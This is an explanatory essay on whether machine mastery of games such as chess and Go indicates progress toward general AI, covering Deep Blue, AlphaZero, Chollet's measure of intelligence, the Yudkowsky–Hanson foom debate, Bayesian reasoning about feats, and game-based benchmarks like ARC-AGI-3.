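# Which capabilities would show progress toward general AI, beyond mastery of games?

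## What did machine victories in games show?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tested programs on board games since before the field had a name. Alan Turing worked through a chess program with pen and paper because he had no computer to run it on, and Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, an East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. After each win, people argued over whether machines had come closer to broad human competence or had only become good at one more game.

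A *narrow system* performs well in one domain but cannot transfer that ability to others. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of task, though definitions differ. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) compares two of them in the journal *Science*. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a person can, whereas OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Generality* is the range of tasks that one system can do or learn, including tasks nobody prepared it for, so it is a matter of degree.

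An *indicator* is an observable capability that people take as evidence of progress toward AGI. It becomes a *threshold* once someone defines it precisely enough to tell whether a system has met it. Strength at chess was an indicator, and the Fredkin Prize turned it into a threshold by rewarding a win over the human world champion in a regulation match. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

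What a system can do is a separate question from where people use it. Speech recognition is still narrow even though it runs on ordinary phones. Mitchell points out that the software can transcribe dictation but cannot respond to it intelligently. Wide adoption therefore does not prove that a system is general. Price, law and habit also affect how fast a capability spreads, so a system may be capable even if adoption is slow.

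### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue combined a search function and an evaluation function, both of which go back to a chess design Turing published in 1952. The search function looks ahead through possible moves, much as human players do in their heads, and the evaluation function gives each position a score for how good it is (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

The minimax rule combines looking ahead with scoring positions. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on to some depth, and scores the positions at that depth. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move with the lowest score for the program and that the program will choose the one with the highest. This gives each first move a score against the opponent's best replies, and the program plays the move with the highest score. A refinement called alpha-beta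 search skips branches that cannot change this choice.

Deep Blue's builders report that it had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, and that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In three minutes it could examine every line of play to a depth of about twelve single moves, and it followed forcing lines further.

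People had built much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge into its evaluation function. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team enlarged the function from around 6,400 features to over 8,000, including features for king safety and pawn structure. Some of the new features corrected weaknesses that the team had noticed in the 1996 games. The engineers judged the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches designing, testing and tuning the evaluation. The move generator was also specific to chess, a hardwired eight-by-eight array with one circuit for each square of the board. Deep Blue would have needed different chips even to play checkers.

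Mitchell recounts that some scholars had expected a machine to need general, human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, but Deep Blue won without it. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, also concludes that chess does not require such intelligence, because fairly simple programs now outplay every human. He argues that chess exercises only a narrow band of human thinking, since a few pieces with exactly defined behaviour take turns moving on a grid. The match was less a sign of progress toward AGI than evidence that chess was a poor indicator of it.

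### How "AGI" became a popular term

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to computer scientists of the late 1990s and early 2000s who were reacting to projects like Deep Blue. They felt that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the field's original goal of a broadly capable, humanlike machine.

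Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, the year of Kasparov's defeat, in an article on nanotechnology and international security. A contributor to the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he wanted a less controversial book title than "Real AI", and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's article only later.

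Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the label was pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly making no progress. She added that many of the "narrow" goals, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. DeepMind's work after the Lee Sedol match partly supports her view.

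### AlphaGo Zero's loop

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from records of expert human games. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random play and had no human games to imitate.

The system is built around one neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It takes a board position and returns *p*, a list of probabilities used to suggest moves, and *v*, an estimate of whether the player to move will win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

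Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the proposals. Before each move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play down a tree of possible continuations. At each branch, it takes the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of the network's valuations of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the network first assigned to the move and *N* is the number of visits so far. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rated most probable and shifts, as visits accumulate, toward those with the highest average valuations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages for the moves that led there.

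After the last simulation the visit counts yield a new list of move probabilities, *π*, which is usually much stronger than *p*. The program draws its move from *π*, plays the game to the end, and records the result, *z*, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the winner poorly. The second is large when the network's suggested moves differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small to reduce overfitting. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games for training the next network.

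The search still matters after training. The fully trained network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with the search. A 200-point gap gives the higher-rated player about a 75% chance of winning.

AlphaGo Zero's published results come from two training runs. The first lasted about three days and 4.9 million games, after which AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The second used a larger network and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. That version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero used the often-quoted four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play its matches. Adjusting the network during training required 64 workers with graphics processors and 19 other servers, and generating the self-play games required additional hardware.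 At 0.4 seconds a move, and assuming 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take about twelve years to play one after another, so many must have run in parallel to finish in three days.

### A general method is not a general system

Later in 2017, much the same team extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to both games and to Go. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. It won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The team used the same settings for all three games, except that it scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

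The team trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of the three games, so no single instance mastered all of them. Each started from random parameters, and its training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 more to train the network.

| Game | Board | Moves the network can represent | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8 × 8 | 4,672 | 44 million | 9 hours |
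| Shogi | 9 × 9 | 11,259 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 19 × 19 | 362 | 21 million | 34 hours |

The chess network has outputs for knight moves and pawn promotions but none for placing a Go stone, and its input format cannot represent a Go position. The Go network learned from scratch, so it gained nothing from the chess network's skill.

A *general method* is a training procedure that people can use to train a separate, capable system for each of many domains. A *general system* is a single trained system that works in many domains without retraining. AlphaZero was strong evidence of a general method within board games, but no evidence of a general system. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that AI capabilities can rise very fast, but granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

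The method still has value, because AlphaZero's engineers did not have to write down what makes a chess position good, as Deep Blue's did. AlphaZero also searched far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, 80,000 a second against 70 million. The AlphaGo Zero team points to very similar algorithms in robotics and industrial control, but they describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. They also list what they gave the program in advance, including perfect knowledge of the rules, the legal moves in every position and a way to score finished games. Anyone teaching it a different game would have to supply these again.

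### What games provide and work does not

The features of games largely explain why machines mastered them first. The rules are fixed and complete, and the score is indisputable. Games also take very little computation to simulate. According to Togelius, an ordinary modern computer can simulate millions of moves a second in classic board games. A program can therefore practice almost without limit, and its losses harm nobody.

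He learned the value of this from robots. For his doctorate, he planned to have them learn from their mistakes, which would have required thousands of attempts at each task, each taking perhaps a few minutes. A simple experiment would have lasted days. The robot could break down before the end, and its behaviour changed as its batteries drained and its motors warmed up. At three minutes an attempt, a single robot would need about 250 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played games of chess.

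Manufacturing shares that difficulty. It has a fairly clear score, since an inspector can measure a part against its specification, and the laws of physics do not change. But there is no complete description of a workshop's state, which includes worn tools and slightly warped parts. Simulations only approximate friction and contact, and real practice uses up material and machine time.

Most paid work is harder to score than a game. An employer may not know for months whether a legal strategy or a hiring decision was good, and two competent people may never agree. Many of the rules are unwritten, and clients change their minds. No simulator reproduces an office with its customers, and a system can't practice by failing millions of times in a real one. Parts of programming and mathematics are more like games, because a computer can run software against tests or check a formal proof. One would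 therefore expect early success in those parts, even from systems that do much worse at other work.

One drawback of a clear score is that people can raise it without improving the AI. Togelius describes a car-racing competition in which early entries used neural networks, trained by simulated evolution, to keep the car on the track. Most of the best later entries relied on simple hand-written rules for that and used learning only for the smaller job of working out the track's shape. They drove better, but Togelius thinks the change had very little to do with intelligence in general.

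### One trained system, many tasks

Large language models have at least some of the generality that the game-playing systems lacked. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a phrase, which is as definite a goal as winning at Go, but the text it learned from covers nearly every subject people write about. AlphaZero needed a new training run for every game, whereas the same trained GPT-4 can draft a letter, translate it, write a program and answer a question about contract law at a user's request.

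Researchers disagree about how much machine victories in games showed. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme, described in Scientific American, that classes systems as narrow or general and grades each by performance, so a system can be superhuman and still narrow. They placed the ChatGPT and Gemini of that time at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI", because these systems could do a wide range of nonphysical tasks at least as well as an unskilled person. Their paper does not specify which tasks to test, or how many separate a narrow system from a general one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argue in a *Nature* commentary that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California,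 Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different and sometimes conflicting abilities.

Mitchell makes the more practical objection that a language model may pass the bar exam because it can reason about law or because its training text contained very similar questions and answers, and the mark would be the same either way. A person with that mark could probably also do related tasks that the exam didn't test. Nobody can assume this of a language model, so the useful question is how far its ability extends beyond the tasks covered in its training.

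## Why does a new feat in one domain not prove general ability?

We can reasonably expect a person who plays chess very well to be able to learn bookkeeping or Portuguese too. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also help with learning other things. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for machines. A chess program may not have acquired its skill the way a person does, so the skill reveals little about what else the program could learn.

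Developers can raise a program's skill without improving its ability to learn. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with their thousands of chess features, or supply more training data. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. His simplest example is a table that stores situations with good responses. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its response. With enough entries, the table could handle any video game, because a game can generate as many examples as the developers want. But it would be useless in a situation unlike any of its entries, and a bigger table for one game would not help with another.

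OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, shows how skill gained through extensive practice can be narrow. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

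### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much it learned from practice, and how far the final test differs from that practice. Without its subscripts, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

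The average is over the *scope*, the set of tasks under consideration. For each task, *θ* is the skill level at which the evaluator counts it as solved, and *ω* is the value the evaluator places on solving it. Someone measuring humanlike intelligence would set *ω* high for tasks that matter to people and to zero for the rest.

*C* is a curriculum, the series of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that reaches *θ* half the time gets half the credit.

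The remaining terms use algorithmic complexity, written *H*. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces *s*, and *H*(*s* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when given *b*. Let *S* be the shortest program that reaches skill *θ* in the final test, and let *A* be the system before training.

*P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains at the start:

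*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* stands for experience. At each step of training, new data may reduce the part of *S* that the system still lacks. *E* is the sum of these possible reductions, divided by *H*(*S*). Data adds nothing if it is irrelevant or the system has already absorbed it. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count, but only the first counts for a quick learner.

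*GD* is generalization difficulty, which measures how much the test requires beyond what would have sufficed in practice. Let *R* be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Then

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *A*) / *H*(*S*)

This is zero if *R* and *A* already provide the whole solution, and it approaches one if they provide almost none of it.

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. Suppose a program learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". A very short rule that calls a point true if it is greater than zero fits both. The next point is at −0.1 and its correct label is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. That program is longer, but it keeps information that the short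 rule leaves out.

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Three systems are each certain to learn the same task to the same level. Both *ω* and *θ* are 1, and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long.

| System | Priors, *P* | Experience, *E* | Difficulty, *GD* | Score, *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
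| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The first system, built for the task, started with 900 of the 1,000 bits, so it had little left to learn. The other two started with 100 bits each, but the slow learner needed the same lessons repeatedly. The three would tie in a contest, although the quick learner scores twelve times as high as the first system. If the quick learner reached the required level in only half of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.30.

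Nobody can calculate such a score exactly for a real system, because no program can compute *H* for every string. Researchers would have to approximate it, and Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. A language model's training text belongs in the denominator, as priors if measurement starts after training and as experience if it starts before. In practice, outsiders usually can't find out how much of that text was relevant to a given test.

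Learning efficiently matters when a system must deal with situations its developers did not foresee, because they can't train it for those in advance. Chollet built a set of puzzles called ARC to test how well systems handle such situations. He accepts that efficiency doesn't matter when the task is fixed and doing it is the whole aim. A client who needs a contract checked, for example, does not care whether the software learned contract law from a hundred examples or a hundred million.

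### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

A narrow feat might still be evidence about how general systems will arise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed about this in 2017. Since 2008 they had been debating "foom", Yudkowsky's name for a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly, over weeks or even hours, that it far surpasses everything else in the world. Hanson also expected fast growth, but spread across many systems and firms that trade with each other.

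Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not general, but he counted it as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. As he recalled, Hanson had doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each domain and specialised parts from many companies. Yet AlphaGo Zero used nothing people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, and it came from a single laboratory.

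Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs took only about two years to go from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them. He had mostly based his case for foom on AI systems that redesign themselves, but Go programs improved this quickly without doing so. He reasoned that if even broadly capable systems had to advance slowly, one domain at a time, with parts from a large market, then a system without humanlike generality should not have advanced this way.

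Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself. He pointed out that people also had the complete rules, yet took centuries to learn to play well. He argued that if Hanson now believed the wider world contained facts no AI could learn quickly, Hanson should write down that assumption so others could watch for evidence against it.

His point about human knowledge is strong, because AlphaGo Zero surpassed programs that had learned from expert games. The comparison with human learning is less convincing, because very little outside games offers the kind of practice AlphaGo Zero had.

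Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system's abilities could grow relative to those of the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Software sorts lists better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than they do in many fields. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. He praised its developers and expected others to find more tools, but doubted that this was the last one needed or anywhere near it.

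Hanson's main reason was experience with software. Programmers have many simple and powerful tools, but they still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. Architecture can matter most in a small tool, but the mass of detail matters more in a large system. Hanson thought the best evidence about whether broad ability requires complexity would come from systems that already have broad ability, such as the human brain. One capable Go program that happened to rely mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence either way.

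A reader objected that Hanson was treating the result as essentially no evidence. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having *N* simple general tools and having *N* + 1, and asked whether the reader thought it was stronger evidence than that. The reader did, because this tool seemed to give a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier ones had, but Hanson disagreed.

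The dispute was therefore about how unusual AlphaGo Zero was. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson described progress as "lumpy" when it comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He granted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it fitted the pattern of the previous 70 years of computing. He said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, as could evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly said in a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky seemed to be overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo was.

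### What language models did to each position

Another reader of the 2017 exchange proposed a better test than any single program. If AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex, that would count in Yudkowsky's favour. Large language models came close to passing this test. Most share one basic design, the Transformer, and developers made them more capable largely by enlarging them and training them on more data. Yudkowsky later wrote that generalizing systems turned out to need even less architectural complexity than he had argued.

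*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom: Whose Predictions Were Better?*, a 2023 review of the debate, gives Hanson a poor rating for his prediction about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson had called Cyc promising, while Yudkowsky had dismissed it. Language models now far surpass Cyc without needing its facts. A commenter adds that Hanson's outlook seemed to imply that each skill would need custom engineering, which would have made the success of deep learning very surprising.

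In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Those predictions look poor in hindsight, because progress in the following years depended on enormous increases in computing power. He also expected AI designs to remain so varied that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another, whereas Hanson correctly expected designs to converge. The review gives Hanson a slight edge overall, but several commenters dispute its verdicts, partly because both men's predictions were hard to pin down.

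It is harder to judge who was right about the role of human knowledge, which matters most for the 2017 argument. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but language models depend on an immense quantity of human writing. One commenter on the review would have given this point to Hanson, since the systems attracting attention in 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts and game-playing programs were the exception. Simple learning methods have replaced writing knowledge into programs by hand, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but the knowledge still came largely from people.

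Because AI systems improved so much through scale alone, Yudkowsky now finds it more plausible that AI could stay at or somewhat above human ability for a while before any foom (rapid self-improvement) began.

Hanson responded in *Foom Update*, which he wrote before language models were in wide commercial use. He acknowledged that relatively simple architectures had done well on an "impressively wide range of tasks", and that the new systems suggested that architecture substantially affects performance. But he thought they were only weak evidence about advanced general AI, which he still thought was a long way off. They did not improve themselves, and the best were not much better than the second and third best, as one would expect if progress were spread among many developers.

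He also noted that they were far from displacing people in any substantial share of their work. That part of his reply is more dated than the rest, because companies now use such systems widely, but it is still useful to judge them against the whole economy, as he did. In a 2026 review of the evidence on AGI timelines, Robert Wiblin found that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, and he counted the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure that gap include a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

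Language models therefore weakened Hanson's claim that one simple tool can't go very far, but they have not shown that such a tool can achieve general AI. No record at Go could have settled that question.

### Proxy tasks

A *proxy task* is an easily scored task that stands in for an ability that is hard to measure. Early computer scientists wanted to know whether a machine could think, but had no good way to score thinking. Chess games had clear results, and playing them seemed to require thought. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed what people were known to do when playing chess, including planning, evaluating, redefining situations and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities to win.

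Chollet argues that people learn chess using general abilities that they can also use to learn much else. A machine can succeed at chess without those abilities by taking shortcuts that have nothing to do with human thought, such as minimax search. Hanson told AI Impacts in an interview that researchers in the 1960s reasoned that if they could solve chess, they could certainly do anything. He thought they had not appreciated how wide the range of tasks was. He also said that an experienced researcher who hears of a success like AlphaGo's can list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier.

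One test can indicate a person's general ability because human abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. Psychologists call this pattern a general factor, and Chollet compares it with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on a sprint, a marathon, a swim and sit-ups, they would expect the results to be correlated, so a good sprint time would be some evidence of general fitness. But the correlation is a fact about human bodies, and it does not extend to a machine such as a motorcycle, which would win the sprint but could not do a sit-up.

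The bar exam is a proxy of the same kind. Examiners can't watch a candidate practice law for ten years, so they set a test that takes days. This works fairly well for people, because they usually have to learn to read closely and reason about legal rules to pass, and they already have ordinary human abilities such as remembering last week's meeting. GPT-4 could pass the exam while lacking some of what a practicing lawyer needs. It had no lasting memory of a client's affairs, could make mistakes in a long chain of reasoning, and sometimes stated invented facts with confidence.

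The features that make the exam convenient also kept it from revealing these gaps. Each question includes all the facts of the case, can be answered quickly and has a mark scheme. Real clients leave out facts or get them wrong, and a case can last for years. GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any candidate could read, so it could rely on recall where a person would have to reason. Mitchell's worry about memorised questions is one version of this problem, but the exam would be a poor proxy even if every question were new.

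The score is still useful to someone who wants short legal questions answered, and the same model's results on other exams add evidence of breadth. The mistake is to apply an inference that works for human candidates without checking that the reasons it works for them also hold for the model. Forecasters seem to have made this mistake. For years, people tended to expect self-driving cars too early, while AI systems often mastered artificial tests sooner than predicted.

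### How far should a feat move an estimate?

Under Bayes' rule, how much a feat should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the feat is if the system is general than if it is narrow. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real system. They also simplify by treating generality as something a system either has or lacks.

Suppose an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of being general. The system then performs a feat that a general system would manage with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.6. Imagine 1,000 such systems. A hundred of them are general, and 90 of those succeed. Nine hundred are narrow, and 540 of those succeed. Of the 630 successful systems, 90 are general, so the estimate rises to

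90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

Now suppose that a narrow system would succeed with probability of only 0.05. Then 45 narrow systems succeed instead of 540, and the estimate becomes

90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 67%

Even if a general system could perform a feat, the feat is weak evidence of general ability when a narrow system could easily have done it too. Observers of chess put the chance that a narrow system could master the game close to zero, but ordinary search on fast hardware was enough.

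A narrow system is more likely to achieve a feat if its developers know the task in advance and can engineer for it, as IBM did. A perfect simulator lets it build skill through practice, and training text that contains similar questions lets a model succeed by recall. A narrow system is less likely to succeed if the task is secret or new, or if it must do many different things without further training. Knowing how a system was built can matter even more than knowing its results. AlphaGo Zero's network had no way to represent a chess position, so no number of wins at Go could have made it a general system.

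Failure is also informative. With the first set of numbers, 10 of the 100 general systems fail and so do 360 of the 900 narrow ones, so a failure should lower the estimated chance that a system is general from 10% to about 3%. Passing an easy test may be only weak evidence of general ability, but the test can still be good for ruling out systems that fail it.

The same rule clarifies the 2017 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether simple methods could lead to broad ability. Hanson expected researchers to find a powerful simple tool occasionally even if simple methods couldn't lead to broad ability, so one more such tool hardly changed his estimate. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view made something like AlphaGo Zero unlikely, so he considered the result substantial evidence against that view. They could have agreed on every fact about the program and still disagreed about how much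 its success should change the estimate.

### The goalpost objection

People who are impressed by AI often complain that once a machine does something that supposedly required intelligence, sceptics decide that it never did. Researchers call this the "AI effect". The writer Pamela McCorduck observed decades ago that whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, critics replied that this was not thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* begins with a current version of the complaint. Its writer asked a friend when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence, and he replied that it already had, since most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman.

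Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this complaint most strongly in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that a hypothesis is dogma, not a scientific theory, if it is revised after each new success to predict failure at the next step. Their own case doesn't rest on any single test. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises it as a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models meet both, and that few people reach the level above, revolutionary scientific discovery.

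Chollet argues that the AI effect confuses a process with its product. A person who works out how to solve a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program, which only records the solution, has not. A human chess player both learns the skill and uses it, so people rarely need to separate the two. Deep Blue played the chess, but its engineers did most of the learning. On this view, a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

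That is a good defence of the critics who discounted Deep Blue, but it does not show that the standard stayed the same. Serious researchers once believed that chess required general thought, and they gave up that belief after a machine won. But people should give up an indicator when they find that a machine can satisfy it by a shortcut. *The AI Progress Paradox* offers a further explanation, which is that some problems, such as self-driving cars and AGI, reveal their full extent only as people solve parts of them. The goal therefore seems to recede almost as fast as the field approaches it.

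The explanation is plausible, but someone who would never be convinced could also give it. Bayes' rule helps tell such a person from a sceptic who is weighing the evidence. Even in the weaker of the two cases above, a success raised the estimate from 10% to 14%. Sceptics who don't raise their estimate at all after repeated successes must believe that narrow systems were as likely to succeed as general ones every time, and they should have said so beforehand.

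The argument from Chen and his co-authors is also stronger than an inference from a single feat. A narrow system might well win at chess, but it is much less likely to converse, solve olympiad problems and reason at expert level in several fields. Still, these abilities may not be as separate as they look. If a model learned all of them from the same body of text and practice problems, these abilities may share the same limits. One good performance on a task that the training did not cover would then be better evidence of general ability than many exam results.

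Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and his co-authors, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and argues that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that each advance in capability is real, but that the field has no shared rule for judging what an advance shows about generality. A survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In Google DeepMind's scheme, the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI is "Competent AGI", and its paper reports that no public system has reached that level. Someone using that scheme could agree with Chen and his co-authors about every test result and still reject their conclusion.

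Sceptics accused of moving the goalposts can answer most convincingly by committing to a prediction in advance, much as Yudkowsky asked Hanson to do. Before the next feat, they would name the task, how much help the system may have, and how likely they think a narrow system is to succeed. Enthusiasts should do the same, and say which failures would lower their estimate.

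## Would learning unfamiliar games be a sign?

Engineers could prepare Deep Blue and AlphaZero for their games in advance. They can't prepare a system for a game it first encounters during the test, so it has to work out how to play while playing. Some researchers therefore still consider games good evidence of general ability, provided the system is tested on many games it has not seen before.

### Sampling from all the games people might design

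Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose the broadest version of this idea in *AI GAMESTORE*, which is to test machines on "all conceivable human games", meaning games that people design for other people. They would compare each machine with a typical person who has had the same playing time. They reason that people invent games partly to prepare for life, so games as a whole require nearly every human skill, from planning to dealing with other people. Nobody can test a machine on every possible game, so they would sample games, most often choosing the kinds that people are most likely to invent and share.

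For a first sample, the team collected 7,500 chart entries from Apple's App Store, covering five categories in 15 countries, and 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then helped them narrow these to 100 games that a person could play within a few minutes, that had a measurable score and that needed little specialist knowledge.

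Using the original games would have raised copyright problems, and they might have been in the models' training data. The team therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, write a new version of each game from a description. Automated tests caught bugs, and then a researcher played the game and asked for changes, in about five rounds on average. Each game took around half an hour to make.

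The team recruited 106 people online, and each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL-32B and Claude Opus 4.5. These models are too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next moves. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes.

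The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100 in each game. This is a geometric mean, which penalises failures heavily. A model that equalled the median person in half the games and got the minimum score of 1 in the rest would average only 10. The tested models made almost no progress in 30 to 40% of the games and scored between 10 and 30 in most of the others. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. Slow reactions explain little of the gap, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games.

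All seven models date from 2025, so the 8.5 figure doesn't cover newer ones. The experiment was also a weak test of learning. Two minutes is little time to learn a game, and the games imitate popular ones, so both people and models probably recognised many of the genres. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 games are mostly casual and cover only a small part of what they want to sample.

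### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

ARC-AGI-3 is stricter about unfamiliarity. It is the third version of the ARC puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019, and it comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model then reached 87.5%. In response, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the puzzles were a suitable measure of intelligence. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and the best models now score above 90% on it.

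The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small video games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of five keys, undo or select a cell, but each game uses only some of these actions. Nothing happens until the player acts, so speed doesn't matter. Each game has several levels, and the player must finish one to reach the next.

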